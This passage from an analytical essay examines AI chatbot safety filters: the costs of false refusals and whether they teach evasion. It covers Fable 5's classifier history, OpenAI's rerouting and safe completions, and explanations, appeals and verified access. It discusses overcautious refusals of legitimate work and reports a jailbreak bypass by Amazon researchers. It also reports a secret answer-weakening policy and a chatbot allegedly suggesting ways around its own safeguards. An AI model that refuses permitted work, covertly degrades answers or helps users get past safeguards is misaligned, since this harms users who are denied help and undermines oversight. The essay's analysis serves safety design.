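Here p is the average of the two shares being compared and d is the difference between them. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe it as widely adopted in universities and industry.

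Suppose 2% of users with the looser filter later disguise a rightly blocked request, compared with 2.5% of users with the stricter one. Then p is 0.0225, d is 0.005, and each group needs about 14,000 people. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, Lehr replaces the 16 with 21, which raises each group to about 18,500.

These numbers hold only if everyone in the stricter group is exposed to the extra refusals. If only a tenth of users ever ask about the affected topics, the overall difference between the groups shrinks to 0.05 points, and each group needs about 1.3 million people. A large developer has that many users, but few outside researchers could recruit them. Enrolling only people who asked about those topics before the experiment would bring each group back to about 14,000.

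Missed evasions also increase the number of people the test needs. If the researchers detect only half of the evasions in each group, they will be comparing 1% with 1.25% and will need about 28,000 people per group. This is a realistic problem because polite lies about a user's job are especially easy to miss.

The rule also depends on the number of people, because a thousand messages from one person provide less evidence than messages from a thousand different people. In one set of 29,936 conversations, accounting for repeated use by the same people made Kireyev's margin of error 6.55 times as wide. For estimating the effect of a refusal, those conversations were only about as informative as 700 independent ones.

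A laboratory study can be much smaller because its effects should be larger. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% takes about 300 people per group, or 1,200 for all four groups. A study of that size would almost certainly miss a half-percentage-point difference, so a null result wouldn't rule out a small effect among millions of real users.

### Results that would count against the claim

A developer should decide before running any of these tests which results would change its mind. Several would count against the claim that false refusals teach evasion:

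- In a large experiment, users with the stricter filter disguise rightly blocked requests no more often than the others, and the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a difference of half a point.
- Users with more false refusals get better at rewording harmless requests but stop when a block is justified. They have learned something, but it hasn't transferred.
- People whose retries succeeded in the laboratory evade no more than people whose retries all failed. Practice would then have added nothing, although resentment could still matter.
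- Any increase in evasion disappears within a day or so, which would point to a burst of anger.
- After a filter change, evasion rises just as much among users whom the change didn't affect.
- Specialists who are randomly assigned to a filter that wrongly refuses them every day evade no more than specialists who rarely meet a refusal. They get the most practice, so if the claim fails for them it is unlikely to hold for someone who meets two false refusals a year.

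## Deciding how much a filter should block

No developer is known to have run these tests, but anyone who runs a filter still has to choose a threshold. This requires comparing the damage done by harmful requests that get through with the damage done by false refusals, then considering whether the choice would change if false refusals teach users to evade the filter.

### Three costs of a threshold

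Suppose a filter misses M harmful requests, each doing an average harm of H, and makes F false refusals, each costing an average of L in lost time and goodwill. Suppose also that each false refusal teaches enough evasion for an average of q extra harmful requests to get through later. The expected cost is then:

cost = M × H + F × L + F × q × H

H includes only harm that the chatbot makes possible. If an attacker could get the same help from a search engine or another model, a request that the filter misses does little extra damage.

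The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Here H is $1 million, L is $1 and q is one in 1,000. These values and the loose and strict filters are invented.

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | False refusals | Harm from misses | Loss from false refusals | Harm from learned evasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 500 | $20m | $500 | $0.5m | $20.5m |
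| Middle | 5 | 5,000 | $5m | $5,000 | $5m | $10m |
| Strict | 1 | 50,000 | $1m | $50,000 | $50m | $51m |

The strict filter is the cheapest of the three, at about $1.05 million, if users don't learn to evade filters. When they do learn, it becomes the most expensive and the middle filter is cheapest.

More generally, tightening a filter is worthwhile only if:

extra harmful requests caught / extra false refusals > L/H + q

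When H is very large, L/H is close to zero, so inconvenience alone is a poor reason to loosen a filter against catastrophic misuse. But q doesn't shrink as H grows, because learned evasion leads to the same kind of harm that the filter is meant to prevent. Moving from the middle filter to the strict one catches four more harmful requests but adds 45,000 false refusals, which isn't worthwhile if q exceeds about one in 11,400.

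For minor harms, the same amount of learned evasion may not change the choice of filter. If H were $1,000, the middle filter would cost $10,000 without learned evasion and $15,000 with it, and would be the cheapest either way.

Nobody has measured q, and plausible guesses fall on both sides of one in 11,400. Suppose one false refusal in 100 turns someone into a habitual evader, who sends 3,600 requests over the next year. If that person is as likely as anyone else to ask for something harmful, they will send an average of 0.36 harmful requests. If evasion adds ten percentage points to a harmful request's chance of getting through, q is about one in 2,800 and the middle filter is best. But suppose nine tenths of harmful requests come from determined people who would have learned evasion anyway. Then q falls to about one in 28,000, and the strict filter is best.

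Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 contains an example of this trade-off. On Claude.ai, Anthropic gives the model extra safety instructions. In tests without the separate classifiers, these instructions raised the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. They also raised false refusals of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects from 0% to 0.34%. At those rates, if 100 of a million requests were harmful, the instructions would produce about five more safe responses and 3,400 more false refusals, or about 700 false refusals for each additional safe response. Most everyday requests are less sensitive than the test prompts, so there should be far fewer false refusals in practice.

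### Why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with biology blocked

Anthropic's older classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Fable's underlying model outperformed software built specifically for proteins, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

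In biology, too, good and bad purposes can require the same steps. Anthropic pointed out in August that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. It added that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic could not reliably tell the two apart, and chose to block the scientists as well.

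Anthropic could instead have held the model back until it had a more accurate classifier, which it estimated would take weeks or months. In the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi writes that the practical alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was being sent back 100% of the time. Fallback also keeps L low, since the user loses only the difference between Fable's answer and a weaker model's.

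This is a good argument for launching with a broad filter, though it would have sent biologists back to Opus far more than 5% of the time. The argument is weaker for keeping the filter broad once a more accurate one is possible. It also leaves out users learning to evade the filter, because nobody can practise on the filter of an unreleased model.

### How the filter changed from July to November

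Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

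The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* reported that Fable had refused to look for unused lines in source code without first switching to Opus. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could alone trigger a block. "Unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust, so a Rust programmer could set off the filter by writing ordinary code.

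The July classifier is hard to justify on the cost formula alone. It prevented little harm, because other models offered the same help, and it caused more false refusals. But Anthropic also needed to get its model back on sale and reassure the government, which the formula leaves out.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block, in four categories:

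| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, though the margin may catch some |

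The August change to the biology filter differed in kind from July's. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. A more accurate classifier can reduce all three harms. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. But it gave no figure for misses, so some of the improvement may have come from accepting more of them.

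Fable 5.1 followed in September. Its cybersecurity filter let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked searches in compiled programs, whose code is no longer in readable form. Anthropic reasoned that people who have the source code are more often defenders. Anthropic also set a wider safety margin than it would otherwise have wanted, because the new model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1 still blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. In an internal test with an automated attacker, it was about as hard to defeat as Fable 5. It is an improvement, whatever the value of q, for a filter to block less harmless work while resisting attacks equally well.

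Anthropic has used the term "false positive" in two ways, which makes some of this history harder to follow. In June it applied the term to harmless requests that it blocked on purpose. The September system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which would exclude much of the margin. Under that definition, a developer could widen its margin, refuse more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives. By September Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but it still deliberately sent a virologist's routine work to Opus.

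In November, Anthropic let more professionals apply for looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but it announced no general move away from this approach in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 kept strong safeguards in both areas. Anthropic still calls the blocks "intentionally broad" on its help page and warns people doing cybersecurity work to expect frequent fallbacks.

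A broad filter can also drive away a developer's customers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Rerouting in Codex

OpenAI had already tried fallback in Codex, its programming agent. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it used the older GPT-5.2 to handle requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Developers complained on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that Codex had moved them to the older model without telling them.

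Silent rerouting, like Fable's hidden safeguard, gives users little chance to learn evasion, but it may make each false refusal more harmful. A programmer who gets a worse answer from the older model may spend an hour looking for a mistake in the prompt, when a notice would have explained the problem at once. The developer also hears about fewer errors, since people can't report a block they haven't noticed.

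For its most capable cybersecurity models, OpenAI now also looks at patterns across requests through its developer platform. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the models. The page refers to a seven-day period. If the customer hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access.

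This approach shifts false refusals from ordinary users to specialists. Suppose a provider limits an account after five flags in a day, and each user sends 100 requests daily. A user with a false positive rate of 0.5% would reach the limit about one day in 6,000, while a specialist with a rate of 10% would reach it on about 98% of days. The limit also discourages users from practicing evasion, because each failed retry brings them closer to losing access, but someone honestly clarifying a request runs the same risk.

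### Does a safety margin absorb evasion or train it?

Anthropic argues that blocking a wide margin of harmless requests around the harmful ones makes jailbreaks less dangerous. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, so a user with a minor jailbreak may get into that margin without reaching anything dangerous.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and they become dangerous at 80. A filter that starts blocking at 75 has a margin of five points, and one that starts at 50 has a margin of 30. If a clumsy disguise lowers a request's score by ten points, a dangerous request that scored 80 will score 70 and get past the first filter but not the second.

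Real jailbreaks lower some scores more than others. Some unlock a specific harmful behaviour and leave the rest of the filter intact, while a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A margin does little to stop either kind. At the end of June, though, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor.

The Amazon technique was a good test of the argument, and the margin worked as Anthropic had designed it to. The researchers got past the classifier but reached only routine defensive work. The government still treated the bypass as a serious failure, and Anthropic responded by training a stricter classifier. If false refusals do teach evasion, this could become a loop in which harmless users find ways into the margin, the developer closes them, and the stricter filter refuses more harmless users. The Amazon researchers were professionals, however,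 so the episode shows only how evasion can lead to a stricter filter.

A wide margin defeats weak disguises, but the main objection to it is that it pushes persistent, harmless users to practise stronger ones on the requests it blocks. In the example, a harmless request that scores 78 needs to lose only four points to get past the filter that fires at 75. To get past the filter that fires at 50, it has to lose 29, while a dangerous request scoring 80 has to lose 31. Anyone who persists until the harmless request gets through has therefore found a change almost large enough for the dangerous one.

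This objection matters less if most people give up or accept the fallback, as they seem to, or get through by explaining themselves truthfully. The users most likely to persist are specialists whose ordinary work scores just below the dangerous range and who can't get a good enough answer from a weaker model. For them, checking who they are is probably better than moving the threshold for everyone.

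There is also a little evidence that practice in the margin has not produced many skilled evaders. By September, after nearly three months of wide margins, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 that it rated critical. If there were many skilled evaders, their methods should eventually have begun to reach dangerous content. But a jailbreak is rated critical only if it is powerful, broad and easy to use, so ordinary users could gradually get better at evasion for a long time without anyone noticing.

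Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could also miss learned evasion. It rates a technique by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily it leads to an attack and how easy it is to find. A technique that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a trick that 10,000 people use to get harmless coding help would get the same rating as one that a single person used once, even though the number of users is what matters for learned evasion.

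### How much ordinary users' skill matters

Professional tests suggest that casual tactics rarely defeat Fable's cybersecurity classifiers. Before the launch, one of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. A programme that rewarded outsiders for finding flaws produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

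The results for Fable 5.1 were similar. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers obtained one in four sessions, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

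Practice on homework questions should barely help users evade a filter this strong, so q in the cost formula would be close to zero. But Anthropic arranged most of these tests, and they covered only cybersecurity, so they can't establish that its other filters are as strong.

Inventing a reason for a request takes very little skill, and casual tactics like this should work better when the model's own judgement is the only protection. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by context that made a harmful request look legitimate. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5.

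However, the model itself almost never refused harmless test prompts, so it gives users little reason to learn evasion, even though it is easier to fool than the classifiers. The classifiers that refuse harmless users most often are hard to fool with anything dangerous. Learned evasion would therefore do much damage here only if people picked up the habit from a strict classifier and then used it where the model's judgement is the only protection. That could happen within one product, or when someone moves to a product with no separate classifiers.

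Even a filter that is easy to evade can stop some misuse. Most refused users in the public chat logs sent nothing more in that conversation, and some people with a passing harmful idea will presumably give up too. A developer who loosens a filter to avoid teaching evasion loses this deterrent. The loss hardly matters for low-stakes subjects such as swearing, but for serious ones it may outweigh the benefit of keeping a few users from learning to evade the filter.

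### How harmless evasion hides attackers

Harmless evasion, such as needlessly coded spelling, makes attackers harder to spot because developers look for signs of evasion to find them. Anthropic relies on this kind of monitoring to catch attacks that get past its classifiers. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives.

Suppose 50 attackers disguise their requests each week, and monitoring software detects 80% of disguises. If a filter produces 5,000 false refusals a week and one in 100 leads a harmless user to try a disguise, the software will flag 40 attackers and 40 harmless users. A team that has time for 80 cases a week can review them all. If a stricter filter produces 50,000 false refusals, the software will flag the same 40 attackers and 400 harmless users. The team can then review fewer than a fifth of the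 cases and, if it picks them at random, will find about seven attackers.

A sensible team would review requests on the most dangerous subjects first rather than pick at random, so a novelist's disguised question about predators would be reviewed last. This works much less well for a virologist, whose honest questions resemble an attacker's. Harmless evasion therefore hinders monitoring most when specialists do it, and specialists are also the users a filter with a wide margin refuses most.

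This harm is easier to measure than q. A developer can ask reviewers what share of the evasion they investigate turns out to be harmless and check whether that share rises after the filter becomes stricter.

### When the person evading is the one at risk

Unlike biology and cybersecurity filters, self-harm filters mainly protect the user, who may be young or in crisis and may want to get past them. To do so, the user only needs to evade whatever the chatbot uses to recognise distress.

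Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In a complaint filed in San Francisco that August, his parents alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death, and suggested how to get around its own safeguards. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that he had broken its terms by getting around its protections.

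The dispute offers little support for the claim that false refusals teach evasion. The safeguards were meant for someone in the teenager's position, and his parents say the chatbot suggested the workaround, not that he learned it from being wrongly refused. But the dispute does count against the idea that ordinary users' skill never matters, since both sides describe him getting past safeguards.

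A developer also can't solve this problem just by lowering the threshold, because a stricter filter would refuse more people who only want to talk about how they feel, like the user in Tang and colleagues' study who came away feeling watched. For self-harm, the people wrongly refused are often the same people the filter is supposed to protect. If one of them stops confiding in the chatbot, or learns to hide what is wrong, the filter will be less likely to detect when the danger becomes serious.

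## Deciding what a refused user is told and offered

Wherever a developer sets the threshold, some harmless requests will score above it. The developer must choose what to give the people who sent them, which could be a flat refusal, part of an answer, a question about their purpose, or an answer from a weaker model. The choice affects how much a user can gain by rewording the request. If it works, a user who was flatly refused gets the whole answer, while one who already had a partial answer gets only the missing part.

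### Answering in part

People dislike partial answers much less than refusals. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people each rated eight replies prepared by GPT-4o. Before showing each reply, the researchers gave the person a harmless or malicious motive for asking the question, such as collecting old jokes for a coffee-table book. Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that suggested something related, a partial answer or a full answer. Partial answers cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People liked full answers best, even to malicious questions.

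The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and gave no sign that the chatbot was holding anything back, so some of their advantage may come from people not noticing. That hardly matters when someone asks for a joke, but a nurse who asks about an overdose and gets a few general remarks may take them for a complete answer. The participants also had no real need for the information and no chance to retry, so the experiment shows which replies annoy people least but not which ones make them less likely to try again.

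A developer can give a user a partial answer and be open that it is partial. OpenAI trains its models to do this with a method it calls safe completions. Its earlier models were trained to either comply or refuse based on the prompt, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily wording could change that decision. OpenAI's o3 was given two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the more neutral prompt and flatly refused the blunter one. A user who tried the blunter prompt first and then the neutral one would have learned that rewording works.

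Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the prompt. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between three responses. It answers harmless questions directly, gives general guidance without operational detail when the rules restrict a subject, and otherwise declines with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, the model practises on more prompts and earns a reward for each reply:

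reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1, and a useful alternative or a clear reason for declining counts towards helpfulness. In an invented example, a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. The reward is 0.6 for the general answer and 0.1 for the other two, so the model learns to give general answers to such questions. The same calculation makes false positives less harmful to users. If the safety grader wrongly gives a harmless full answer only 0.4, the model will learn to answer in general terms, which is still better for the user than a refusal.

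Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless ones. Most of the gain therefore went to people the older model had probably been right to refuse, although the grader had labelled some ambiguous prompts as malicious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful and just as safe. Human reviewers also compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's rules. They found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful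 in 30%.

This training should give people less reason to invent a harmless purpose, because the model withholds dangerous detail whatever purpose they state. People still have some reason to hide a harmful intention, since under OpenAI's rules stating one gets a refusal even for general information that the model would give anyone else. Persistent users can also build on a partial answer, as jailbreaks often begin with general discussion and then press for specifics. Yuan and colleagues tested single prompts, so their results don't show how well the method works when users keep pressing.

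*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead aims to keep the model refusing the same requests, while steering it towards explaining its refusals and offering constructive alternatives. Neither approach changes what happens when a separate classifier blocks the request.

### Asking about the user's purpose

A model could instead ask why the user wants to know, though both honest users and liars can answer easily. In the earlier example, the filter blocked 5,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones. If 90% of the harmless users and 60% of the harmful ones gave a convincing reason, the model would then answer 4,500 harmless requests and 57 harmful ones. A developer might accept that for a filter on swear words but not for one on pathogens.

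Asking refused users for a reason also teaches them that giving one gets an answer, so the obvious next step is to invent one. It is better to ask for information that changes the content of the answer. If a chatbot asks whether a medicine is for a child or an adult, a person who lies gets advice for the wrong patient. Users then get the most useful answer by telling the truth, and the chatbot collects information without making them pass a test.

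Even a truthful statement of purpose may not be enough to decide whether to allow a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone patching software or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI therefore checked who the users were.

### Falling back or making the user wait

Falling back to a weaker model reduces the reward for evasion because the user gets most of the answer immediately. In the earlier example, disguising a request took three minutes and had a 40% chance of saving 30, for an average gain of nine minutes. If the weaker model's answer saves 20 minutes, a successful disguise adds only ten, and the average gain falls to one minute. If the weaker answer saves 23 minutes, trying the disguise wastes time on average.

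Falling back to a weaker model works only if that model is good at the task. Anthropic sends Fable's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. It offers no fallback to people who try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. An ordinary person using another company's app may also get no fallback, unless that company has turned it on.

OpenAI has also tried making the user wait. When certain GPT-5.6 models receive a possibly risky request about biology or cybersecurity, the user may see a notice that additional safety checks are running. The user can wait for the answer, which appears if it passes, or retry with a faster, less capable model. This is a good design for harmless requests because the user gets the answer by waiting and has no reason to reword the request.

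It works less well for specialists. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the extra checks can temporarily run on everything it sends, even requests on unrelated subjects, and new flags extend the period. A security analyst with a run of false positives could then have to wait for a reply about a holiday booking.

### Showing the block or hiding it

The clearest test of hiding a block is Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 with a policy of secretly weakening some answers about AI development. The company dropped the policy within about a day. According to Goldman, the policy appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and critics felt that a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't.

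Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company had expected a hidden safeguard to be narrower than a visible one and so cause "very few false positives", but came to see hiding the safeguard as "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now visibly fall back to another model, and developers receive a reason for each refusal.

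Anthropic's argument was partly right. A safeguard that nobody knows about can be narrow because nobody is looking for ways around it, and a narrow filter wrongly blocks fewer people. But Anthropic disclosed this safeguard on the day it released the model, so well-resourced AI developers, the people it most wanted to stop, knew to look for it, while ordinary users had to guess whether it had affected them.

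A user who suspected a safeguard behind every poor answer would mostly be rewording prompts that no filter had touched. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are poor for ordinary reasons (the 5% is invented for illustration), a safeguard that weakens answers in 0.03% of traffic accounts for only about one poor answer in 170.

A hidden safeguard, like silent rerouting in Codex, prevents users from repairing a request or reporting a mistake. Deliberately vague partial answers cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Developers can reasonably keep the details of a filter secret, but users should always be able to see that it has fired.

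### When explanations improve matters

Once users can see a block, the developer has to decide whether to explain it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations work when a chatbot refuses repeatedly. They assigned 599 people to one of five conditions. In one, the chatbot never refused, and in the other four it refused rarely or often, with or without an explanation. Each person judged 18 responses to general questions, some correct and some containing invented facts.

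Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Even when refusals were rare and explained, people were slightly less satisfied overall than with a chatbot that never refused. Refusing also did not make the chatbot seem careful, since people rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a chatbot that answered everything.

These refusals had nothing to do with safety. The chatbot said that it could not find enough information or that its information conflicted, so it neither accused anyone of anything nor withheld an answer it could have given, and nobody had a reason to look for a way around it. A safety refusal might provoke people more, in which case a good explanation could help more, or it might make them distrust any reason they are given. The result is still a reason not to expect better wording to make up for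 a filter that wrongly refuses a toxicologist every day, when that user needs fewer false refusals.

Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. A developer who chooses refusal messages by user satisfaction alone could therefore end up preferring a confident wrong answer from a weaker model to an honest refusal.

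Volunteer moderators on Reddit remove posts and only sometimes explain why. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed a sample of 32 million posts and found that people who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from automated accounts, which is encouraging for chatbots because they will have to automate nearly all of their explanations.

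But the study was observational, and moderators who explain removals may run better communities in other ways. Fewer removals could also mean that some users had become better at avoiding notice. Most of the explanations also taught users a community's rules, which they could follow by posting something else. A novelist whose question about predators is blocked has broken no rule, so an explanation can help only by showing why the filter misclassified the question. The same information would be useful to someone probing the filter.

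### Explanations that help repair also help probing

The conflict depends on how much detail the developer gives.

| What the user learns | Use for an honest user | Use for someone probing |
|---|---|---|
| A filter fired | Can switch models or report a mistake | Knows that this attempt failed |
| The subject, such as biology | Can tell whether the filter misread the request | Knows which filter to work on |
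| Where the trigger was: the message, a file or a search result | Stops rewriting the wrong text | Knows which part to change |
| The exact words or score | Can repair the request at once | Can measure the effect of every change |

Suppose a detailed explanation raises the share of honest users who repair their requests from 40% to 60%. Then 1,000 more of the 5,000 people wrongly refused get an answer. If the explanation also lets 10% of the 95 dangerous requests eventually get through instead of 5%, about five more of those succeed. The explanation is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does less than about 210 times the harm of a false refusal. That could be true for a filter on crude jokes, but it isn't for one on biological weapons.

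Naming only the subject might help half as many honest users and let through one extra dangerous request for every ten batches of this size. The limit would then be 5,000 times. These shares are invented, but the comparison suggests that the first few words of an explanation give the most help for the risk they add, because they tell an honest person a lot and a determined attacker could usually have guessed them.

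The third row of the table deserves more attention. Telling users that an attached file or a search result triggered the block would prevent a lot of pointless rewording, and on most subjects it would reveal little.

Developers can also publish detailed rules in advance, as Anthropic did for its cybersecurity filter. A programmer can check them to see whether a task is allowed. These rules are less useful to an attacker than a reason given for each refused attempt, because they don't show how the classifier scored any particular wording.

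### What retry advice and billing teach

Anthropic's advice that editing a message before retrying often helps is true and convenient, and it does no damage for most harmless requests. But it doesn't tell users what to edit or that the new version should still be truthful, so it doesn't distinguish clarifying a request from evading the filter. A student whose biology question is blocked could follow the advice by adding the name of the course, deleting an alarming word or pretending to be a doctor. If any of these works, the student learns that the filter responds to wording.

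OpenAI gives more careful instructions. It tells blocked users to check the request against its usage policies first and, if it is allowed, to retry it with a narrower scope and only the context needed to explain the outcome they want. It suggests leaving out technical details that a defensive or safety purpose doesn't require. It warns that "changing the wording does not change whether a request is allowed", and adds that a safety notice does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

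Someone who follows this advice asks for less, so even a person with bad intentions would get a safer answer. But advice to focus on a defensive outcome also shows people what kind of purpose to claim, and it doesn't help a researcher who needs the omitted details. Still, it teaches honest users that the limit applies to what they ask for, which is much better than teaching them to look for acceptable words. Anthropic could get most of the benefit by adding a sentence that asks users to clarify what they mean without changing who they claim to be.

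Users learn something else from being charged for blocked requests. Anthropic bills for requests about biology, AI development or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) even when it blocks them before any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. If a filter stops a reply partway through, the user pays for the request and for the part already produced. A fallback answer costs extra, although Anthropic credits some of the expense of starting again on another model.

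Charging for blocked attempts is a weak deterrent to well-funded attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens for that model. At that price, 10,000 blocked attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $160. Ignoring any discount for repeated text, an honest researcher whose conversation includes 200,000 tokens of papers and data would pay $1.60 per blocked attempt, 100 times what the attacker would pay.

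The advice encourages that researcher to try again, but another attempt adds to the bill. Higher charges should reduce practice in evasion, but they discourage honest attempts to fix a request just as much. They may also make a false refusal feel like a fine for something the user didn't do. A fairer scheme would waive the charge for, say, an account's first 20 blocks in a year. A regular user at a 0.5% false positive rate would expect about 18 and usually pay little or nothing. Attackers could spread their attempts over many accounts, but 10,000 free attempts would take 500 accounts, a pattern the developer could look for.

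### Appeals

An appeal gives refused users a reason to explain their request honestly to someone who can overturn the decision, instead of rewording it and trying again. It also gives them a chance to be heard, which research on procedural justice finds people want. Most of what chatbot developers offer falls short of this. Reporting a mistaken block to Anthropic helps future users more than the person who reports it. At OpenAI, a thumbs-down doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on an account, but users who are repeatedly blocked can send its support team the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

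Individual review seems easier to get for people a company has already vetted. Fintable (2026) published an e-mail in which Anthropic's safeguards team offered an approved cybersecurity user a form for disputing false positives and promised to "review the specific block". Ordinary users get a feedback button, having had no chance to establish good faith.

Volume is the main obstacle to offering refused users a proper appeal. Suppose one in 50 wrongly refused users appeals and each case takes five minutes. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a million requests would produce 100 appeals and about eight hours of work. A billion requests would need more than 8,000 hours. The work falls in proportion to the false positive rate, so only a developer with an accurate filter can offer a proper appeal.

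A developer could first review appeals from accounts with several disputed blocks in a month, since those users lose the most and get the most practice at rewording. Reviewers could also apply each successful appeal to similar requests from other people. Even a quick appeal will come too late for someone who wants an answer right away, so appeals can supplement fallback but not replace it.

### Who gets verified access

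Verified access can distinguish users whom neither filters nor coders of chat logs can tell apart. A pharmacist and an impostor can type the same sentence, but only the pharmacist can produce the right documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such checks through their trusted access programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI calls its cybersecurity programme Daybreak and describes its biology programme in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

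| Programme | Who can apply | What they must show | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Photo ID, a description of their security work and, for organisations, registration details and secure accounts | Free users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff test systems by attacking them | Certifications, accreditation or past test reports, plus background checks | Individuals, and new firms without recognised credentials |
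| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test them, and a need that the lower tiers don't meet | Operators who only defend such systems |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | Adults on eligible paid plans in supported regions | Identity and a physical security key for signing in | Under-18s and people in other regions |
| OpenAI, life sciences | Selected institutions with service agreements | Biosafety and security controls, and a suitable use | Independent scientists and institutions without a contract |

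Access programmes for cybersecurity are more open to individuals than those for biology. An independent bug hunter can join the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, where the target for a decision is two days, whereas a scientist without an institution has no route into OpenAI's life science programme. The stakes in biology partly justify the difference. A university can also vouch for a laboratory's safety controls, while a person working alone can't easily prove theirs. But the rule makes access depend on a person's employer, and an unaffiliated biologist with a harmless question has the same need as one at a large institute.

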